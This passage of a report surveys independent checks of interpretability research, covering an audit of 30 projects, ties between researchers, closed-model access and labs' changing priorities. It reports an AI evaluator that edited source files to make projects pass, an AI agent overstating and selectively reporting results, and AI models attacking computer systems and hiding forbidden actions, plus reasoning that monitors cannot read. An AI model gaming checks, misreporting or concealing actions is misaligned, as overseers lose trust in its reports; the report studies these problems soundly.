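The researchers applied it to 30 projects. In ten, an AI agent had tried to replicate published work, including the indirect-object, greater-than and docstring circuits, induction heads, modular addition and a network that picks the largest number in a list. Another ten were an AI agent's own studies of open questions, such as how a model detects sarcasm. Only the last ten consisted of human-written code for existing research, including ROME and function vectors.

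| | AI replications | AI studies of open questions | Human-written code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks passed | 75.0% | 75.7% | 78.9% |
| Projects without adequate measures of uncertainty | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| Average time for a human to evaluate | 1 hour | 2.3 hours | 3.35 hours |

Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. A project could fail these checks and still have correct findings. The reproducibility checks covered minor faults such as redundant code, and one failure in three runs was enough to fail a project. Missing statistics seem to explain most coherence failures, since 80% of projects lacked them. The plan and the code disagreed in 23.3% of projects, and the same share did not justify their choices or conclusions well enough.

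Some of the individual problems were serious. The AI agent replicating the indirect-object circuit concluded that its work "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although the circuit it found kept −4.2% of the model's performance. That circuit differed from the original, so its poor performance is not evidence against the original. In a replication on predicting acronyms, the agent calculated a correlation of 0.66 from only the first 20 examples without saying so. The correlation on the full dataset was 0.72. Among the human-written projects, the code was missing for two reported experiments on removing concepts from a model.

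The AI evaluator agreed with human experts on more than 80% of the checks. Agreement fell to about 45% on average when the evaluator could read only the final report or could not run the code. This suggests that reviewers who only read a paper will miss a lot. However, the three human experts co-wrote the study, and each project had only one human assessor. The tests of generalisability were lenient, because a single example was enough to pass.

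### Researchers who know one another

The field is small, so few checks are completely independent. For example, the open-problems review by Sharkey and colleagues has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, EleutherAI and several universities. Two of them, Neel Nanda and Atticus Geiger, took opposite sides in the dispute over misleading patches.

Nanda also co-wrote Anthropic's 2021 framework for analysing transformers, and later led the replication of Anthropic's workspace experiments on Qwen. The 2026 reanalysis of Othello-GPT was less independent, because researchers from the earlier Othello studies carried it out. An outside researcher replicated the belief geometry result with new code, which makes that check more independent than the other two.

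A check by a former colleague is still useful. The result of an experiment on an open model doesn't depend on who runs it, and anyone who doubts it can repeat the experiment. Nanda's team reported that the poetry and arithmetic experiments had failed on Qwen, so its link to Anthropic did not stop it from publishing unfavourable results. Former colleagues may also know practical details that a stranger would get wrong, which makes a failure easier to interpret.

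But such checks can't rule out a mistake that both groups share. Researchers who learned the same methods may use similar prompts and the same ablations and software, and may leave out the same controls. For example, a replication that copied the design of the original gradient-descent study would not have included the model with random weights that later seriously weakened the study's conclusion. Personal ties may also affect which findings people choose to test and how bluntly they describe a failure, but this is hard to measure.

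The harshest critics are sometimes insiders. Cammarata attacked evidence he had helped produce, though he still has a stake in the outcome because his employer is developing the alternative.

### What helps outside researchers, and what holds them back

Models with downloadable weights help most. The Pythia models are especially useful because they include versions trained from several random seeds and copies saved throughout training. Trott also recommends OLMo 2.

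Shared tools reduce the effort further. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved Jacobian lens that sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate Jacobian for each and gives little weight to clusters with poor readouts. It also includes an improvement from another lens on LessWrong. They released the code, the finished lenses and a demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B, so outsiders can try the method without access to Claude.

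Coding agents can save time too. The AI evaluator usually took less than 30 minutes on a project produced by an AI agent and about an hour on human-written code. But it needed supervision, because in early runs it sometimes changed the source files to justify a pass, against its instructions. An agent that replicates a famous result may also repeat the conclusion from its training data, which the researchers suspect happened with the indirect-object circuit.

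Closed models remain the biggest obstacle to independent checks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that outside safety researchers would get "employee level" access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than Altman had promised. The pilot is meant to evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so it would not necessarily let anyone test a theory of how the models compute.

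Replications are harder to judge when papers don't report variance. Suppose one paper reports that a circuit keeps 87% of a model's performance, and a second group gets 80%. The two results agree if repeated searches usually differ by ten points, but something has probably gone wrong if they usually differ by only one. Circuit searches can vary a lot even on the same task, yet four of the ten human-written projects lacked an adequate measure of uncertainty for their main results.

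Time also limits independent checks. *The Story is Not the Science* points out that reviewers often can't run a study's code even when they have it. The human experts in that paper took more than three hours on average to evaluate a human-written project, and repeating an experiment on a large model with new code could take much longer.

### Commercial interests and changing priorities

Some of these theories now matter commercially. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* says Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, which Anthropic has backed. At the time, OpenAI staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* says the talks were about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that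 Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

Goodfire therefore has a financial interest in whether people believe its claims about neurons, and it is also one of OpenAI's outside assessors. OpenAI's rules for assessors cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Goodfire's position makes outside tests of the neuron results more valuable, though it doesn't show that the results are wrong. Transluce, which has also published evidence for neurons, is another of OpenAI's assessors.

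The largest companies are also changing what they study. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain neural networks fully by breaking them into understandable components. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now gives more priority to work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It is also studying how models think at other levels of abstraction.

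Lindsey gives several reasons. Reading a model's written reasoning may become less reliable for catching problems, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Claude and other AI models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. The team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's alignment.

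Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar move a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Nanda, Lewis Smith and others. The team turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where it could measure progress. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet could tell that it was being tested. Steering the model's activations, a simple method, had worked better in that study than more complex methods.

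These changes could leave more of the testing of complete explanations to universities, smaller organisations and independent researchers, who mostly have to use open models. Safety investigations may still provide useful tests, for instance if an explanation of why a model misbehaved correctly predicts when it will do so again. But a monitor's usefulness doesn't show that the theory behind it is correct.
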